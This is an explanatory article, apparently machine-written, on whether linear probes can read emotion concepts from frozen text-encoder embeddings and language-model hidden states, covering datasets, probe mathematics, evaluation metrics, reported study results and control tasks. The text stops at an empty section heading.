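# Can emotion concepts be read linearly from text-encoder embeddings, and what does probing accuracy show?

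## What are text encoders, emotion labels and linear probes?

A text encoder is a model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Search engines compare embeddings to find documents on the same subject, and some image generators work from an embedding of the user's request. To test whether an embedding contains information about the emotion in a text, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the embeddings of texts labelled by emotion and check its predictions on texts they held back. The meaning of a good score depends on the encoder, the labels and the probe.

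### From a text to an embedding

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The simplest encoders do little more than this. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a widely used benchmark for text encoders, describes how the older system GloVe maps each word to one fixed vector and then averages the vectors. Because these static vectors are the same in every sentence, "afraid" contributes the same numbers to "I was afraid" and "I was never afraid". Averaging also discards word order, so "The dog frightened the boy" and "the boy frightened the dog" get identical embeddings, even though the boy is scared in the first and the dog in the second.

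Most current encoders are transformers, which pass the token vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. By the last layer, the hidden state for "afraid" can depend on whether "never" came before it.

The encoder then has one hidden state per token, and pooling is usually used to reduce these to a single vector for the whole text. Mean pooling averages the hidden states. For example, if a three-token text has the final hidden states (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), its embedding is (1, 1). Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state. It suits GPT-type models, where a token's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one reflects the full text. Some downstream models, which take an encoder's output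 as their input, skip pooling and use one vector per token.

Real embeddings are much longer than two numbers. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent encoders whose embeddings contain 768 to 4,096 numbers. No single number has an agreed meaning. Developers commonly train encoders on pairs of texts so that related texts get similar embeddings and unrelated texts get different ones. This kind of training doesn't require emotion labels. Five of the twelve encoders also accept an instruction along with the text. For one of them, Ciani and colleagues used "Classify the emotion expressed in the text", so they had already directed the encoder toward emotion before probing its embeddings.

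Freezing an encoder means leaving it unchanged while the probe learns. *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022), for example, uses the embeddings as fixed input features and trains only the classifier. Fine-tuning, the alternative, also adjusts the encoder's weights. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the transformer BERT to recognise emotions in Reddit comments. Unlike a frozen encoder, a fine-tuned one can learn emotional distinctions from the experiment's labels, so its score is a poor guide to what the embeddings contained beforehand.

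### How the datasets describe emotion

Psychologists do not agree on one way to describe emotion, and the datasets follow different schemes. The psychologist Paul Ekman identified six basic emotions from facial expressions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. He regarded them as biological and common to all cultures. Each emotion is a category that a text either belongs to or does not.

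Robert Plutchik proposed eight primary emotions: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. He arranged them in a circle with similar ones side by side, gave each several levels of intensity, and allowed them to mix.

The dimensional approach represents emotions as points in a three-dimensional space instead of as categories. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, arousal how activated, and dominance how much in control the person is. In *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), for example, "banquet" is more positive than "funeral", "nervous" has more arousal than "lazy", and "fight" has more dominance than "delicate". *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) puts contentment at 0.75 for valence, 0.22 for arousal and 0.564 for dominance, and sadness at −0.896, −0.424 and −0.672. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, and much of the difference between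 them is in dominance.

Four datasets built on these schemes supply most of the labels that matter here.

| Dataset | Contents | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | about 58,000 Reddit comments | 27 emotions or neutral, by three or five raters per comment; often merged into Ekman's six plus neutral |
| NRC-VAD (version 2) | 55,001 English words and phrases | valence, arousal and dominance, each from −1 to 1 |
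| NRC-EIL | close to 10,000 entries covering almost 6,000 words | intensity from 0 to 1 for each of Plutchik's eight emotions |
| MTEB Emotion | 20,000 English tweets | one of anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise |

The two lexicons rate words in isolation. In Mohammad's *The NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon (NRC-EIL)* (2020), "condemn" has a higher anger rating than "irritate", and a word can have entries under several emotions. The tweets' labels are close to Ekman's list, but with love instead of disgust. Hugging Face, which hosts the tweets, lists their annotations as machine-generated. Muennighoff and colleagues print one tweet that begins "i feel so inhibited in someone elses kitchen" and is labeled sadness.

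Merging emotion categories changes what a probe's score measures, even when the comments are the same. When Demszky and colleagues reduced their 27 emotions to Ekman's six, they put every positive emotion, from admiration to relief, under joy, and every emotion they had marked as ambiguous in sentiment under surprise. A probe that detected only pleasantness would do well on joy in the merged version but would be nearly useless for separating gratitude from pride in the original.

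### The linear probe

A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the vector under study, W holds the weights, b is a constant called the bias, and g converts the raw result into a prediction. The choice of g depends on the kind of label.

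For a yes-or-no category such as "fear or not", the usual probe is logistic regression. With x for the embedding and w for the weights it computes a score z and turns the score into a probability p:

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, by minimising −Σ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training texts, where y is 1 for a fearful text and 0 for any other. When each text has exactly one of several emotions, the probe computes a score z_k for each emotion k and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j). When a text may have several emotions, as in GoEmotions, researchers can train a separate yes-or-no probe for each one. Ciani and colleagues did this and counted an emotion as present if its probability was 0.5 or more.

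Ratings such as valence need no conversion, and the prediction is simply ŷ = w·x + b. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(y − w·x − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A probe on a 4,096-number embedding has 4,096 weights, so it can fit a small training set by chance. The penalty makes this harder. Ciani and colleagues used a variant called elastic net, which also penalises the absolute values of the weights and can push some to exactly zero.

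The arithmetic is easy to follow with three numbers in place of thousands. Suppose an encoder gives the sentence "I keep checking that the door is locked" the embedding x = (0.6, −0.2, 0.9), and that training has produced a fear probe with w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and b = −0.75. The score is

z = (1.5 × 0.6) + (−1.0 × −0.2) + (0.5 × 0.9) − 0.75 = 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.75 = 0.80

and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.80)), or about 0.69. That is above 0.5, so the decision is "fear". For "The soup was lovely", with the embedding (−0.4, 0.5, 0.3), the score is −1.70, the probability about 0.15, and the decision "not fear". A probe for ratings would stop at the score.

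The weights also define a direction. Moving an embedding along w raises its fear score as fast as possible, and moving it at right angles to w has no effect. For example, adding (1, 1.5, 0) to the first embedding moves it a long way but leaves its score at 0.80, because 1.5 × 1 − 1.0 × 1.5 = 0. Researchers who speak of an "emotion direction" in an embedding usually mean a vector like w. Relying on a single direction limits what a linear probe can detect. If a text were fearful exactly when the first two coordinates of its embedding had the same sign, no set of weights could separate fearful texts from the rest, but a nonlinear probe could.

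Probes differ more in their amount of training data than in their formulas. *MMTEB* (2025), the multilingual successor to MTEB, describes training logistic regression on 8 to 16 texts per label, with at most 100 rounds of fitting. For six emotions, that is 48 to 96 tweets, while TensorFlow lists 16,000 tweets in the training portion of the same dataset. A score from so few examples measures how quickly a probe can learn the emotions from the embedding, and probably understates what a probe could reach with all the data.

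### What counts as a good score

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. We can't tell without a baseline to compare it with. The easiest baseline to beat is a guesser that ignores the text.

Accuracy is the share of texts whose labels are predicted correctly. If six emotions are equally common, random guessing has an expected accuracy of 1/6, or about 17 percent. If some emotions are more common than others, always guessing the most common one does better, and its accuracy equals that emotion's share of the data.

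F1 is calculated separately for each emotion. For fear, precision is the share of texts predicted as fearful that are fearful, recall is the share of fearful texts that the probe labels as fearful, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Random guessing among K equally common labels gives a macro F1 of about 1/K. A probe that always predicts the most common label has an F1 of zero for every other label.

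In this invented test set of 1,000 comments, 900 are neutral, 60 are joyful and 40 are fearful. The rows give the true label and the columns give the probe's prediction.

| | Neutral | Joy | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (900) | 820 | 50 | 30 |
| Joy (60) | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Fear (40) | 6 | 4 | 30 |

The probe labels 895 comments correctly, an accuracy of 89.5 percent. A baseline that always outputs "neutral" scores higher, at 90 percent, although it never detects an emotion and the probe detects three quarters of both the joyful and the fearful comments. Macro F1 gives the sensible ranking, with 0.69 for the probe and 0.32 for the baseline.

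Real emotion data have this imbalance. *Cross Domain Emotion Recognition using Few Shot Knowledge Transfer* (2021) counts 5,512 GoEmotions samples of admiration and 96 of grief. A grief detector that always output "no" would be right more than 99.8 percent of the time. The BERT model that Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned had an F1 of 0.86 on gratitude and zero on grief, and that zero pulls down its macro F1, which was 0.46. MTEB nevertheless uses accuracy as its main measure for classification, with F1 as an extra, and *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) still reports its MTEB classification results as accuracy.

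AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a cut-off such as 0.5. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fearful text scores higher than a randomly chosen text without fear, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 no matter how rare fear is, and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when fear is rare, because even a small fraction of the other texts can outnumber the fearful ones.

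For ratings, the standard measure is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the true rating, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of the true ratings. Always predicting this average gives an R² of 0, a perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that does worse than that baseline gets a negative value. If three words have true valences of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.6 and the probe predicts 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, its squared errors add up to 0.09. Always predicting the average would give 0.98, so R² is about 0.91.

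### Decodable, represented, used

An emotion is decodable from an embedding if a stated kind of probe predicts it better than a stated baseline on texts held back from training. A probing score can show this directly, but only for that probe and dataset. A low score does not show that the emotion can't be decoded, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the probe may not be expressive enough.

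To say that the encoder represents an emotion concept, such as fear, is a stronger claim, because the representation has to hold across wordings and situations. The claim does not imply that the encoder feels anything. Suppose every fearful text in a dataset contained the word "scared". A probe could score perfectly by detecting traces of that word, then fail on the sentence about the locked door. Fear would be decodable in that dataset, but the score would not be evidence of a general concept. That evidence has to come from texts that express fear in words and circumstances absent from the training set, and even then the accuracy may partly reflect what the probe learned rather than what the encoder represents. Belinkov found that researchers take good probing performance as a sign of "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining the terms.

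A downstream model uses the emotion if changing the emotion information in the vector changes what the model does. The probe and the downstream model learn separately, so information that one can extract may have no effect on the other. Suppose a downstream model takes the three-number embedding from the example above and computes only x₁ + 1.5x₂. For the sentence about the door, its output is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Subtracting w from the embedding gives (−0.9, 0.8, 0.4). The probe's probability of fear drops from 0.69 to about 0.06, but the downstream output is −0.9 + 1.2, which is still 0.3.

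## How accurately can a linear probe read emotion from frozen embeddings?

A linear probe reads emotion from frozen embeddings far better than chance, but makes many mistakes. In a comparison of twelve recent encoders, Ciani and colleagues found that the best linear probes explained 64 percent of the variance in words' valence, arousal and dominance, and 52 percent in their emotion intensities. On Reddit comments, the best linear probe had a macro F1 of 0.59. Small neural networks did only slightly better, at 68 percent, 54 percent and 0.60.

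### Twelve encoders and four kinds of probe

Ciani and colleagues tested twelve encoders, nine of them from the top of the MTEB leaderboard. They computed each embedding once and trained four kinds of predictor on the results. The linear probe was linear regression for the two word lexicons and logistic regression for the Reddit comments. K-nearest neighbours predicts a text's label from the labels of the most similar training examples. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) was a small neural network with one to three hidden layers. They tuned every predictor separately for each encoder and dataset, and never split related words between the training and test data.

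The table gives the best result among the twelve encoders for each predictor, so the figures in a row can come from different encoders. The last column gives the lowest linear result.

| Dataset and measure | Linear | k-nearest neighbours | XGBoost | MLP | Lowest linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-VAD, R² | 0.637 | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.677 | 0.413 |
| NRC-EIL, R² | 0.519 | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.540 | 0.336 |
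| GoEmotions, macro F1 | 0.594 | 0.575 | 0.546 | 0.600 | 0.498 |

The linear probe on KaLM Embedding v2, an open encoder with 12 billion parameters, had an R² of 0.637. Its mean squared error was 0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its predictions were typically off by about 0.26. That is accurate enough to tell a very pleasant word from a very unpleasant one, but not to rank two mildly pleasant words reliably.

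For emotion intensity, the typical error was about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error this low is easier to achieve here because 62 percent of the words have a rating above zero for only one of the eight emotions, which leaves less variation to predict. Ciani and colleagues attribute the lower R² to the larger number of ratings per word and the smaller dataset.

The GoEmotions test used Ekman's six emotions plus neutral, and a comment could have more than one label. Labeling every comment "neutral" would give a macro F1 of at most 1/7, or 0.14. Giving every comment all seven labels would score higher, but not much above 0.27, because 91 percent of the comments have only one label. The weakest linear probe scored 0.50.

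Recall was lower than precision for every encoder. With Gemini Embedding 001, Google's proprietary encoder and the best on this dataset, the linear probe had an average precision of 0.72 and an average recall of 0.52, so it was usually right when it reported an emotion but missed almost half of the cases. One likely reason is the fixed cut-off of 0.5. If only a few comments in a hundred are fearful, a probe may give a fearful comment a 0.4 probability of fear, which is far above the base rate but still counts as "no". A lower cut-off would find more of these comments but raise more false alarms. The F1 scores therefore depend on the cut-off as well as the contents of the embeddings.

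The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice between a linear probe and an MLP. On NRC-VAD, the best and worst encoders differed by 0.22 under the linear probe. Size does not explain the difference well. EmbeddingGemma and Nomic Embed v2 both have about 300 million parameters, but their linear-probe scores were 0.553 and 0.413. The ranking also changed between words and sentences. When Ciani and colleagues ranked the encoders by MLP score, Gemini Embedding 001 was first on the Reddit comments but ninth on emotion intensity.

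### What the small gap between linear and nonlinear probes supports

The MLP that did best on NRC-VAD had a hidden layer of 1,024 units. KaLM's embeddings have 3,840 dimensions, so that layer alone has nearly four million weights, while the linear probe has 3,840 for each of the three ratings. The MLP's R² was 0.04 higher. Averaged over all twelve encoders, the MLP's advantage was about 0.05 on NRC-VAD, 0.03 on NRC-EIL and 0.01 on GoEmotions. The other nonlinear predictors usually did worse than the linear probe, and on GoEmotions they did worse for every encoder.

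This is good evidence that a weighted sum can recover most of the emotion information that any of these predictors can. If the encoders had represented fear by giving two coordinates the same sign, as in the earlier example, the MLP would have been much more accurate than the linear probe.

The gap between the linear probe and the MLP can also be small because inconsistent labels limit both, or because the training set is too small for the MLP to learn from. On GoEmotions, KaLM's MLP scored 0.565 and its linear probe 0.588. An MLP can imitate a linear probe, so its lower score must come from how it learned rather than from a lack of information in the embeddings. On NRC-VAD, the MLP did better for all twelve encoders, by 0.03 to 0.07. Some of the information about valence, arousal and dominance is probably nonlinear, and both probes left about a third of the variance unexplained.

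### The effect of asking for emotion

Most of these embeddings were tailored to a type of task. Five encoders received an instruction about emotion, and four others have preset modes for particular kinds of task. EmbeddingGemma's preset for the Reddit comments was called "Classification" and did not mention emotion.

The remaining three encoders accept no prompt, so their results best show what an embedding contains by default. OpenAI's Text Embedding v3 Large had a linear R² of 0.602 on NRC-VAD and 0.471 on NRC-EIL, and a macro F1 of 0.564 on GoEmotions. These scores are 0.03 to 0.05 below the best overall. Emotion can clearly be decoded without an instruction, but this comparison can't isolate the instruction's effect because the encoders differ in many other ways.

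Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner test, but on hidden states of language models instead of embeddings from dedicated encoders. They passed the same texts through Llama-3.1-8B with and without an instruction to identify the emotion, and trained a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at each layer. For tweets, accuracy at the best layer was 0.57 without the instruction and 0.81 with it. For people's descriptions of events, it rose from 0.73 to 0.81. For texts a language model had written to evoke a particular emotion, it was 0.97 either way, so the instruction seems to matter most when the emotion is less obvious.

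The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Maheswaran and Desarkar used a longer version with the same intent, the best accuracy on the tweets was 0.58, hardly better than with no instruction. A probing score therefore depends on the instruction as well as the model. An instruction can make the model identify the emotion and encode it in the embedding. The score then measures how well the model recognises emotion when instructed to, and an application that embeds texts without the instruction may get much lower accuracy.

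### Why maps of the embeddings show weak clusters

Ciani and colleagues also mapped the embeddings from three open encoders in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. On the maps of NRC-VAD, words with similar ratings did not form clusters, although arousal looked easier to separate than valence or dominance. Among the Reddit comments, disgust, fear and sadness tended to cluster, while anger, joy and surprise were scattered. The words in NRC-EIL split sharply into two groups. Judging by the map's colours, anger fell in the same group as joy, trust and anticipation, so the split was not simply between pleasant and unpleasant words.

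The weak UMAP clusters are compatible with the good probing scores because UMAP does not use the emotion labels. It preserves overall similarity between embeddings, which for most texts probably depends more on subject than on emotion. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for subject and one for emotion. A joyful text about football is at (5, 0.5), a sad text about football at (5, −0.5) and a joyful text about cooking at (−5, 0.5). The two football texts are 1 apart, and the two joyful texts are 10 apart. Any map that preserves neighbours will put the football texts together. A linear probe with the weights (0, 1) uses only the emotion coordinate and separates joy from sadness perfectly.

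The k-nearest-neighbours results fit this explanation, because that predictor also depends on overall similarity. It scored below the linear probe on GoEmotions for all twelve encoders. The gap was large for OpenAI's encoder (0.437 against 0.564) and small for Gemini Embedding 001 (0.575 against 0.594), so a comment's nearest neighbours share its emotion more often in Gemini's embeddings than in OpenAI's.

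Ciani and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that frequent labels cover more varied texts, so their embeddings are more spread out. Merging labels probably adds to this spread, since jokes and thanks for favours now both count as joy, but an encoder is unlikely to place them close together.

### Frozen encoders against fine-tuning

On the same merged GoEmotions labels, Demszky and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT had a macro F1 of 0.64 in 2020. That is higher than the best frozen result, 0.60, even though all the frozen encoders are much newer than BERT. Ciani and colleagues note that the cut-off used for the older score is unknown, so a small part of the difference may not come from fine-tuning.

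*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent competition, whose main track covered 28 languages, many of them with few resources for language technology. Teams predicted which of Ekman's six emotions most people would attribute to the speaker of a short text, and the organisers ranked the teams by macro F1. The training sets were small, with 2,768 texts in English, for example. As a baseline, the organisers fine-tuned the transformer RoBERTa on each language.

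In *University of Indonesia at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, Hanif, Yulianrifat and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on embeddings from four frozen encoders with two older multilingual transformers, XLM-R and mBERT, that they fully fine-tuned. They gave two of the frozen encoders, BGE and mE5, prompts about emotion. The table shows the best average macro F1 across the 28 languages on the development data, multiplied by 100. "Boosted trees" refers to CatBoost.

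| Encoder | Frozen, logistic regression | Frozen, boosted trees | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 54.0 | 55.4 | not tested |
| mE5 | 49.7 | 52.5 | not tested |
| Jina v3 | 49.1 | 46.3 | not tested |
| XLM-R | 47.0 | 38.5 | 45.6 |
| mBERT | not tested | not tested | 47.1 |

Hanif and colleagues concluded that classifiers on prompted encoders outperform full fine-tuning. But BGE and mE5 are stronger encoders than the two they fine-tuned, and a fair test must use the same encoder for both approaches. Only XLM-R was tested both ways, and logistic regression on the frozen encoder scored slightly higher than fine-tuning, 47.0 to 45.6. The team did not tune the settings for either approach, which may have hurt fine-tuning more, since some fine-tuned versions of XLM-R scored below 30.

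The table also supports the finding that nonlinear classifiers add little. For BGE with the same prompt, logistic regression scored 54.0 and the boosted trees scored 54.2. The trees reached 55.4 only after the team changed the prompt, which had listed several emotions at once and left out fear. The new prompt named a single emotion, so BGE embedded each text once per emotion. For Jina v3 and XLM-R, logistic regression was clearly better than the trees.

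The averages combine very different scores for different languages. Logistic regression on BGE scored 91 for Marathi, 85 for Russian, 74 for English, 29 for Yoruba and 19 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. Part of the reason is surely that the encoder handles some languages better than others, but the texts also differ. According to Muhammad and colleagues, the Marathi data consist largely of emotive sentences that the organisers asked people to make up, while the Emakhuwa data include news. A sentence written to express sadness is probably easier to classify than a headline that readers found sad.

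For the final test, Hanif and colleagues combined four classifiers on frozen BGE embeddings and averaged 56.6. They beat the organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa in 22 of the 28 languages. In English they scored 74.9, compared with 70.8 for RoBERTa and 82.3 for the winning team, Pai. Pai fine-tuned some large language models, prompted others and combined their answers. So frozen embeddings compete well with an older, smaller model fine-tuned on a few thousand texts, but they are some way behind the best available systems.

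In *Team UBD at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, Păduraru (2025) trained linear probes on frozen encoders for three languages. He then fine-tuned each encoder's last two layers, trained new probes, and kept whichever probe did better for each emotion on the development data. Macro F1 rose from 65.1 to 68.0 in English, from 49.4 to 54.3 in German and from 75.1 to 76.2 in Spanish. The gains are modest, but other developers had already fine-tuned all three encoders on emotion data, so the frozen scores can't be used to estimate how much emotion information an encoder contains without such training.

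### Emotion inside language models

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) probed the hidden states of seven language models in the same way. The models came from the Qwen3 and LLaMA 3 families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and Zhong collected about 400,000 Reddit-style texts and had another language model, Qwen3-32B, label each one with one of Ekman's six emotions or neutral. Because nearly half of the real comments were neutral, they also had Qwen3-32B rewrite some of the neutral ones to express an emotion and write about 60,000 new posts. As a result, roughly three quarters of the texts labelled fear or surprise are rewritten or synthetic.

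Zhang and Zhong's probe took the last token's hidden state as input. They call the probe linear once, but it was a two-layer neural network, so these results do not directly show what a linear probe can do. The test set had equal numbers of examples for all seven labels, so random guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time.

At the final layer, accuracy ranged from 72 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 81 percent for the largest. For the two models that Zhang and Zhong probed at several depths, accuracy rose steeply in the first quarter of the network and peaked before the final layer.

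| Depth in the network | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| Final layer | 78.8% | 76.7% |

The probe performs at chance at the input because, before the first layer, the last token's vector contains no information about any other token. The result therefore doesn't show that individual words reveal nothing about emotion. After the peak, accuracy drops by only about one percentage point in both models. Zhang and Zhong suggest that this is because the final layer is specialised for predicting the next token, which is plausible, but a difference this small doesn't need much explaining.

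When asked to name the emotion, the smallest Qwen3 model answered correctly 51 percent of the time, while the probe on its hidden states was 72 percent accurate. For the largest model, the figures were 79 and 81 percent. The small model's hidden states apparently contain emotion information that it does not use in its answers. However, the probe had an advantage because, unlike the prompted model, it was trained on hundreds of thousands of labels from Qwen3-32B and could pick up its labelling habits.

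Zhang and Zhong present plots with tight, well-separated clusters as evidence of an "internal geometry" of emotion. The plots show the seven probabilities that the probe computed from the hidden states, not the hidden states themselves, so they do not contradict the scattered UMAP maps. Because training had pushed those probabilities apart for different emotions, an accurate probe would produce such clusters even if the hidden states were mainly organised by subject.

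A further experiment tested how long the emotion of a user's message stays decodable while the model writes its reply. The probe predicted the message's emotion from the hidden state and position of a token in the reply. It could do this for hundreds of tokens, but its accuracy fell as the reply went on. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy, surprise and disgust faded much sooner.

Zhang and Zhong say explicitly that this persistence does not imply feeling. It could occur without the model maintaining an emotional state, because the user's message stays in the model's context and attention can draw on it at every token. The reply also contains clues to the user's emotion. Qwen3-32B labelled 56 percent of Qwen3-4B's replies to sad messages as sad, but only 18 percent of its replies to angry messages as angry, so an angry tone can't explain why anger lasted so long. A calming or apologetic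 reply could still indicate that the user was angry. A probe trained only on the reply's words would help to separate these explanations.

### Which emotions are easy to read and which are confused

Ciani and colleagues report no scores for individual emotions. Păduraru reports them, and his linear probes on frozen encoders show no stable ranking of the emotions. These are his F1 scores on the test data, multiplied by 100. The English data have no label for disgust.

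| Language | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1 | 77.3 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 62.4 | none |
| German | 63.8 | 32.6 | 63.6 | 52.5 | 19.2 | 65.0 |
| Spanish | 74.2 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 70.8 | 79.4 |

Fear was the easiest emotion to read in English and the second hardest in German. Păduraru found that scores in both languages rose with the number of positive examples in the training data. This pattern did not hold in Spanish, and frequency doesn't fully explain the German results either, since joy and sadness are about equally common there but their scores differ by 11 points. A low F1 for one emotion may therefore reflect the dataset more than the encoder.

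Surprise does look harder to read than the other emotions. It had the lowest score in German and Spanish, and it usually scored lowest in a test by Maheswaran and Desarkar in which frequency plays no direct part. For each emotion, they computed a direction from the differences between hidden states of texts with that emotion and texts with another one. They then checked, for new pairs of texts, whether the one with the emotion lay further along the direction, which guessing would get right half the time. Surprise had the lowest accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of two models and five datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on the event descriptions, it scored 0.86, while the other emotions scored between 0.91 and 0.97. Surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, so texts that express it may have less in common.

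Zhang and Zhong found that the probe most consistently confused anger and disgust, whose regions in its output were almost inseparable in all four models they plotted. Joy was close to surprise, and fear was close to sadness. The language model Qwen3-32B supplied the labels, so some of the overlap between anger and disgust may come from its own difficulty in telling them apart.

Maheswaran and Desarkar also tested whether directions computed from texts written by a language model work on people's descriptions of events. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy for happiness was 0.97, compared with 0.96 for a direction computed from the event descriptions themselves. For fear it was 0.95 compared with 0.92, and for surprise it was 0.86 in both cases. Each figure comes from the best layer, so all are somewhat optimistic. Even so, accuracy on texts from a different source is better evidence that a direction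 represents an emotion concept than a high score on the dataset it was computed from.

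## How much of a score comes from the probe rather than the encoder?

A probing score depends on the encoder and the probe together, so it can't be divided into a share for each. Researchers can instead train the same probe on random labels, or on embeddings from an untrained encoder, and see how far the score falls. These comparisons are needed because a linear probe on an embedding with many dimensions can fit far more labelings than its simple formula suggests.

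### Why only held-out texts count

Suppose someone labels p texts "fear" or "not fear" by tossing a coin. There are 2^p possible outcomes. The number that a linear probe can reproduce without a single error is

C(n, p) = 2 × Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} binom(p − 1, i)

where n is the number of weights, with the bias counted as one of them, and binom(p − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from p − 1. The result usually carries the name of Thomas Cover, who presented it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) and credited several earlier proofs.

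*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) outlines the derivation, which adds one text at a time. Any labelling of the first p texts that the probe can fit extends to the new text in either one or two ways. There are two ways if a boundary that fits the labelling can pass exactly through the new text's embedding, because tilting that boundary slightly puts the text on either side. Otherwise, the new text's side is fixed. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so C(n − 1, p) labellings can be extended in two ways. This gives C(n, p + 1) = C(n, p) + C(n − 1, p), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

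For example, suppose four texts have two-number embeddings at the corners of a square. The probe has three weights including the bias, and C(3, 4) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so it can fit 14 of the 16 labellings. In the two it can't fit, diagonally opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different ones. This is the "same sign" rule from the earlier example, which no linear probe can detect.

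When there are no more texts than weights, the formula gives 2^p, the number of possible labellings, so the probe can fit them all. A probe on a 4,096-number embedding has 4,097 weights, so it can fit any labelling of 4,097 texts. It can fit exactly half of the labellings of 8,194 texts, and the share drops sharply around that point, from practically all at 7,500 texts to practically none at 9,000. The English training set in the SemEval competition has 2,768 texts, so a linear probe on embeddings of this length could fit every label even if the labels were nonsense.

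The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no n of them are linearly dependent (counting the bias as an extra coordinate that is always 1). Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that this assumption usually fails for data with a low-dimensional structure. If all the embeddings lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, for instance, a probe without a bias would reach the halfway point at 1,000 texts instead of 8,192. Real embeddings probably lie only near such a subspace. A probe can then still fit random labels exactly, but it needs very large weights, which ridge regression penalizes.

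A perfect fit to the training texts is also weak evidence that a probe will work on new ones. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training set can put it in different classes. For random labels and many dimensions, his formula implies that nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are two training points per weight, and that half are still ambiguous at three per weight. He noted that the analysis leaves out the clustering of points by category. Probes can succeed on held-out texts because of this clustering. Labels assigned by coin toss don't follow any clusters, so a probe trained on them has an expected accuracy no better than guessing on new texts.

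### Control tasks for words

Testing on held-out texts prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising whole texts, but it can still memorise what training and test texts share, such as repeated words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the vector of one word in a sentence and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. The vectors came from ELMo, an older language model.

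The control task gives every distinct word a random tag and uses that tag each time the word occurs. If "dog" gets the tag for verbs, every "dog" in the corpus is tagged as a verb. The tags are drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe can solve it only by recognising the word from its vector and memorising the tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

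| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP and the linear probe are about equally accurate on the real tags, at 97.3 and 97.2 percent. But the large MLP can learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, although it also memorises a lot, scoring 71.2 percent on random tags. That score measures how well the probe can do by memorising when nothing else works. On the real tags it may rely on something else, so it doesn't follow that 71.2 of its 97.2 points come from memorising.

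Cutting the MLPs' hidden layer to ten units made them more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to constrain a neural network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

### Control tasks for sentences

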